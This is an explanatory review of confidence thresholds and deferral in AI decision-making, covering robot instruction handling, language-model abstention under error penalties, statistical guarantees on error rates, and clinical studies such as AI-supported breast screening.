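The program estimates the probability of each condition and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear. If the other 10% is the chance that it's ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.5 for executing and 0.9 for asking, so the robot executes. If the other 10% is the chance that it's unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for executing and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. The same confidence that an instruction is clear can therefore lead to different actions, depending on whether the instruction might be ambiguous or unsafe.

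The program estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, combines these answers. Derner then tested the unchanged program with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The figures are average losses per instruction over these six versions. The new domains are a factory cell and a delivery robot. TRUST-NAV is a smart-home test by other authors.

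| Method | Household | New domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| One threshold on the most probable condition | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt without the losses | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY had much lower losses than the prompts, but the prompts had no labelled data to learn from. Its advantage over a single confidence threshold was smaller, and was statistically significant for only two of the six versions on household instructions and for none elsewhere. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any version, while the prompt that stated the losses led to five unsafe executions in 852 cases. CATWAY was also more cautious with clear household instructions, executing 72% of them compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

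The study also shows how a small calibration error can change many decisions at once. A simpler program used only the ten votes, which were often unanimous. Under the loss matrix, it should execute after a unanimous "clear" vote only if the calibrated probability of "clear" is above 0.893. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, calibration on the household data gave a probability of 0.886, so the program asked a question every time. In the new domains, all 42 of the model's unanimous "clear" votes were correct, so none of those questions was needed. The graded ratings avoided this failure because they varied among cases with unanimous votes.

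Derner tested only written decisions, which no robot carried out. The losses reflect Derner's own preferences, though CATWAY kept its advantage over the prompts under most of the alternative losses tried.

### Do language models respond to the cost of an error?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether language models become more cautious by themselves when errors cost more. They told ten models from 2025 that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and "abstain" earned 0. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if c − λ(1 − c) is at least zero, or

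$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence required to answer is 50% when the penalty λ is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. But the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. Their average confidence, calibration and ordering of errors hardly changed, so the higher penalty hadn't made their confidence less informative. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

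Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence and used the result in place of the model's own choice. The table shows average scores, divided by 1 + λ, for penalties of 10 or more. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | HLE, own choice | HLE, formula | GPQA, own choice | GPQA, formula |
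|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

The formula helped a lot, but on HLE all ten models still scored below 0, the score a model would get by always abstaining. This was because they were badly overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.47 and 0.85. On GPQA, where these three models had ECEs below 0.1, the formula brought them just above 0. Turning confidence into a good decision therefore required both the right threshold and reasonable calibration.

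Abstention can still be related to confidence despite these results. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, verbalized confidence helped predict when each of four models would abstain, even after accounting for confidence derived from the model's probabilities. A model may abstain below a certain confidence level but not raise that level when errors have worse consequences.

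DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured such built-in levels by telling eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asking whether to act on it or pass it to a person. When no costs were stated, GPT-5-mini passed half of its cases to a person at a stated accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. They then told two models that an error cost four times as much as asking a person, which means a model should act only when the accuracy is above 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without this information and 63.9% with it, but in 78.8% when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% with more reasoning.

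An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), suggests that models have trouble combining the steps of answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs. Under a scoring rule where answering could lose points but never gain them, models from 2024 refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions, but 93% to 99% of simple gambles with the same payoffs. Using a separate prompt for each step improved results when wrong answers carried large penalties. With a penalty of 8 points, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05.

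DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the expected cost of an error. When the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, the fine-tuned model chose correctly in practically every case, including on a task left out of training. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

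## Does stated uncertainty catch dangerous errors in use?

Published results on error ordering come from labelled test cases. A hospital has to choose a threshold using such cases and then apply it to patients whose diagnosis is still unknown, and a good ordering can lose much of its value in that transfer.

### How much can a few errors show?

A good classifier makes few errors, so even a large test set gives only a rough idea of how well it ranks them. Suppose 1,000 test decisions include 20 errors, and failure AUROC is 0.85. When right decisions far outnumber errors, a common approximation for the standard error is

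$$\mathrm{SE}\approx A\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{(1+A)\,W}}$$

where *A* is the failure AUROC and *W* is the number of wrong decisions. Here it gives 0.054, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.96. Collecting ten times as many right decisions would hardly change this. Ten times as many errors would cut the standard error to 0.017.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared two ways of detecting a model's errors on 164 questions about common misconceptions. A confidence head had a failure AUROC of 0.62, and asking the language model to judge its own answer gave 0.66. The intervals were 0.53 to 0.70 and 0.58 to 0.73, so the test was too small to show which was better. The MedQA test of RLSR and RLCR was also too small, with only a few dozen accepted answers.

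The hospital also needs to know the error rate among the decisions it accepts. Suppose it accepts 300 validation decisions and finds no errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% would produce this result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the true rate could still be nearly 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 3,000 accepted decisions without an error.

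### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The same reasoning works when there are some errors. If *k* of *m* accepted validation decisions are wrong, the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* is the error rate *U* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}U^i(1-U)^{m-i}=\delta$$

With no errors, this becomes *U* = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is 0.99% for 300 cases and δ = 0.05. If the hospital fixed the threshold before looking at the labels, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most *U*.

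In practice, a hospital tries many thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most cases, so a bad threshold has many chances to pass by luck. If 21 independent tests each had a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides δ by the number of tests.

*ShiftGuard* applied this method in November 2026 to a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 92.9% accuracy. It compared five confidence scores at 21 thresholds each, with three sizes of validation set. Because this makes 315 tests, δ fell from 0.05 to 0.00016. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% then requires 171 accepted images without an error, compared with 59 for a single test. The table shows the share of test images that could be accepted under this guarantee using each score. *Distance* measures how far an image's features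 are from those of typical images in the predicted class.

| Validation images | Entropy of the class probabilities | Distance | Class probability, entropy and distance combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | none | none |
| 500 | 80.6% | none | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% | 80.6% |

A poor ordering does more harm when labels are scarce, because one or two confident errors can push the bound over the limit. With 250 images, entropy qualified only because the model classified all 178 accepted images correctly.

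The guarantee is also conservative. Entropy-based selection accepted 846 of the 1,000 validation images, and 15 of those (1.8%) were wrong. The bound on the error rate was 4.0%, but the error rate on the test images was 2.05%. With a single threshold fixed in advance, the bound would have been about 2.7%, so a hospital that considers only a few candidate thresholds can automate more cases under the same guarantee.

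All of this assumes that new cases come from the same population as the validation cases. *ShiftGuard* has no results on changed data. Its code can corrupt the test images, but the published run didn't use that feature. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence in its review of medical work that, when clinical data change, a related family of guarantees is weaker than it appears.

Many studies offer no guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* withheld 1.8% of a model's predictions and caught 35.3% of its errors, which lowered the error rate from 3.40% to 2.24% among the remaining predictions. About two thirds of the withheld predictions were wrong. But the study does not report which images were used to choose the thresholds. If they overlapped with the test images, the result probably overstates how well the method works. Alves and Vermeersch measured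 this effect for one of their weaker scores. They used nine tenths of the answers to choose a threshold for 97% accuracy, but accuracy on the remaining tenth was 94.2%.

### Errors among the most confident decisions

*ShiftGuard* also shows that an extra signal can worsen the part of the ranking that matters most for automation. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and the table shows how many of them were among the images each score ranked as most trustworthy.

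| Images accepted | Entropy | Distance | All three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 461 | 286 |

At 90% coverage, entropy and the combined score look equally good, but at 50% coverage the combined score lets through four times as many errors as entropy. The combined score's failure AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.923 for entropy.

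The combined score came from a logistic regression trained to predict errors, and it was slightly better calibrated than a combination of class probability and entropy alone. *ShiftGuard* suggests an untested explanation. Most class probabilities are close to 1, so confident predictions differ very little in probability, and slight noise from the distance signal can reorder them. The comparison covers one network and one training run, and a better distance measure might do less harm. Still, a developer who adds a signal should count the errors at the coverage the system will use.

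### Automating a language model's answers

Alves and Vermeersch tested deferral on answers from a small Gemma 2 language model. Nearly all the questions asked for a phrase from a given passage, and the model answered 81% of 10,705 validation questions correctly. Their confidence head is a linear classifier applied to the model's final hidden state after the answer.

At a threshold of 0.53, the system could act on 62% of answers with 95% accuracy. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, so reviewers would see about 84% of all errors. The next table compares this head with four other scores, first on familiar questions and then on six datasets not used in training. Laya is a separate model built to make typed decisions, such as whether an answer is correct.

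| Confidence score | Failure AUROC | ECE, familiar questions | Share automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.22 | 62.1% / 20.7% |
| Random forest that reads only the text | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.30 | 22.7% / 0.3% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.11 | 15.4% / 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.0% / 0.0% |

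The two best-calibrated scores allowed almost no automation. Even an AUROC of 0.80 wasn't much use at this accuracy target, because the most confident answers still included too many errors. Rescaling the head's confidence lowered its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006.

On the new datasets, the head's ranking became only a little worse, but its threshold no longer did its job. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Most of this drop could come simply from the model making more errors, since it answered only 65% of the new questions correctly. On familiar questions, that threshold accepted 76% of right answers and roughly 17% of wrong ones. If those shares had stayed the same, accuracy on the new questions would have been

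$$\frac{0.65\times0.76}{0.65\times0.76+0.35\times0.17}=0.89$$

Failure AUROC can stay constant while the share of wrong decisions doubles, but the error rate among accepted decisions can't.

Choosing a new threshold on the new datasets restored 95% accuracy but cut the automated share to 20.7%. This result is a best case because Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold on the same answers they used to measure it. They recommend that people also check a sample of the high-confidence answers to catch any rise in errors.

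### People that a vision system missed

Some dangerous errors come with no stated confidence. If a program that detects people in camera images misses a pedestrian, it outputs nothing for that pedestrian, so there is no number to compare with a threshold. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore train a second network to make a binary judgment about whether the detector has missed anyone in the whole image.

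Their method compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Small networks convert each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector found everyone, and in different directions when it missed someone. The angle between them serves as the confidence score.

The threshold wrongly rejects 5% of the validation images in which the detector found everyone. Zimmermann and colleagues used the same threshold on six collections of unusual images. The table shows the share of people that the detector found, with and without the check.

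| Images | All images | Accepted images only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Average of the six unusual collections | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the check cut the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%. Methods that only detect unfamiliar images helped little there, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the new method. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report the total share of images rejected, so it's unclear how many reviews the check would require.

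The detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the unusual images that the check accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for new kinds of images as well, but its own results contradict this. The ordering was weaker but still useful, with an average AUROC of 0.80. The detector found an average of 55.8% of the people across all thresholds, much more than at the fixed threshold. A stricter threshold would have helped, but choosing it would have required labelled examples of the new images.

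### Breast screening with and without confident predictions

The largest tests of deferral in practice come from breast screening. In 2022, Leibig and colleagues used past mammograms to test a program that decided only the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to radiologists. The combination did better than the program or the radiologists alone. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues introduced CoDoC, which learns when to rely on an AI prediction and when to leave the case to doctors. According to *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), CoDoC showed that selective deferral can improve accuracy and reduce workload in screening.

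*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The AI program gave each examination a score from 0 to 1 and used two thresholds to label 56.7% of examinations normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, leaving the rest unlabelled. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the program showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change or keep the assessment.

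At least one radiologist used the program for 260,739 of the women. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back for more tests hardly changed. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed.

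The normal tags also seem to have separated low-risk examinations from the rest. In the program's group, the radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000, compared with 157 per 10,000 among the other examinations. If nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program, and the number of examinations to read would have fallen by more than half.

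These findings have several limitations. The 20 cancers are a minimum, because the program and the radiologists may have missed some of the same tumours, and any such tumours would come to light only over the following years. Radiologists also chose when to use the program, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged normal, which made the adjustment necessary. Over half of the additional detections were growths that had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these growths might never have caused harm.

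The Swedish MASAI trial avoids self-selection by randomly assigning women to screening with or without an AI program. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the program sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds and include tumours that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports that 105,934 women took part, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't prove a reduction but makes a large increase unlikely. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without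 it.

MASAI is strong evidence for a workflow in which at least one person still reads every mammogram. It doesn't show how safe the low-risk group would be if no one read their mammograms, and it can't separate the benefit of the risk ranking from the benefit of the marked areas.

Even large studies can have too few missed cancers to choose between thresholds. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two ways of replacing the second reader for some mammograms. One would have saved 44% of the reading work but missed one cancer that routine screening had found, while the other would have saved 37% and missed none. A difference of one cancer is too little evidence that the second threshold is safer.

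### New scanners and new patients

A threshold can also become outdated. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography program in the background at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold with data from 2016. Its ordinary AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, but it would have called back far more women than the first human reader did:

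| | First human reader | Program, original threshold | Program, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 10.0% |

(The human figures are for the first period. In the second, the first reader called back 4.7% of women at both services.) Equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the program called back 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer.

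This shift was easy to notice because a rise in callbacks shows up within weeks. A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous and harder to confirm. The callback rate would fall, which might look like an improvement, and many of the missed cancers would appear only at the next screening, which in Britain is three years later. Checking a sample of accepted cases doesn't help much when errors are this rare. At the rate in the German study, a hospital that reread 10,000 mammograms tagged as normal would expect to find one or two cancers.

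Changed images can also affect the two kinds of error differently, which matters when a miss costs more than a false alarm. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. When the test images resembled the training images, the most confident quarter of its decisions were all correct. When the resolution differed, the results were:

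| | All cases | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Normal cases classified correctly | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Abnormal cases classified correctly | 46.1% | 61.1% |

Deferral raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the classifier still missed 39% of the abnormal cases among those it was most confident about. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could conclude that these decisions were fairly safe to automate.

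### Who benefits from deferral?

A single threshold can lower the overall error rate while raising it for some patients. Suppose a hospital has a large group of patients who resemble those in the training data and a small group who don't:

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors without deferral | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Decisions accepted | 809 | 55 | 864 |
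| Errors among them | 9 (1.1%) | 15 (27%) | 24 (2.8%) |

In the small group, the threshold accepts three quarters of the errors but only half of the correct decisions. These patients wait for a doctor more often, and when they don't, the decision is less reliable than it would be without the threshold, yet the overall figures show only an improvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which deferral widened accuracy gaps between groups and sometimes reduced accuracy for the group that already had the worst results, because uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups with little training data.

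A score may also depend on how much information a patient's record contains. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) studied a program that suggests rare diseases from a list of symptoms and other findings, and flags the suggestions it is most confident about. The flagged suggestions were correct for 71% of the patients who received them. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings received a flag, compared with 24.6% of those with more than 15. But the program was nearly as accurate for patients with the shortest records (19.4%) as for those with eight to eleven findings (24.0%). Its confidence score rose with the number of findings, so patients at a first appointment could rarely receive a flag.

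The breast-screening studies are more encouraging. Eisemann and colleagues found that detection rates were 12% to 23% higher with the program in every subgroup they examined by age, breast density and screening round. Kelly and colleagues saw no systematic disadvantage for any group, but their smaller groups included very few cancers. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the share of cancers found by the program was 4.8 percentage points lower than the share found by the first reader, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. At the study's average rate, only about 20 of these women would have had cancer. A hospital will usually have to combine data with other hospitals to learn whether its threshold is fair to a small group.

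### What reviewers do with deferred cases

A doctor who receives a case without a prediction may do worse than a doctor who never had the program, contrary to the assumption behind deferral. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding doubtful predictions undid part of the harm that wrong predictions cause. But clinicians who learned that the program had withheld a prediction missed more conditions, and left more of them untreated, than they did with no program.

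The clinicians seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not favour either answer. The harm appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before, so training or experience may reduce it. For a tumour classifier, a bias towards ruling out the condition is worse than the opposite bias, because misses are most likely on the deferred scans.

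*One Score, Two Decisions* proposes instead that doctors see the list of possible diseases for every patient and that the program only add a mark to those it is confident about. The German screening program required radiologists to make their own assessment before an alert could appear, so they couldn't take the absence of an alert as reassurance while reading.

The normal tags, however, were visible from the start, and they may have affected how carefully radiologists looked. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a label, and 99 seconds for those marked highly suspicious. Among normal-tagged examinations, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the group that used the program and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group that didn't. This difference is consistent with a reassuring tag making readers less attentive, but it could have other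 causes, because there were only 20 and 25 cancers and the groups weren't randomly assigned.

Radiologists also rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Some of those rejections will have spared women unnecessary tests, and others may have left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.
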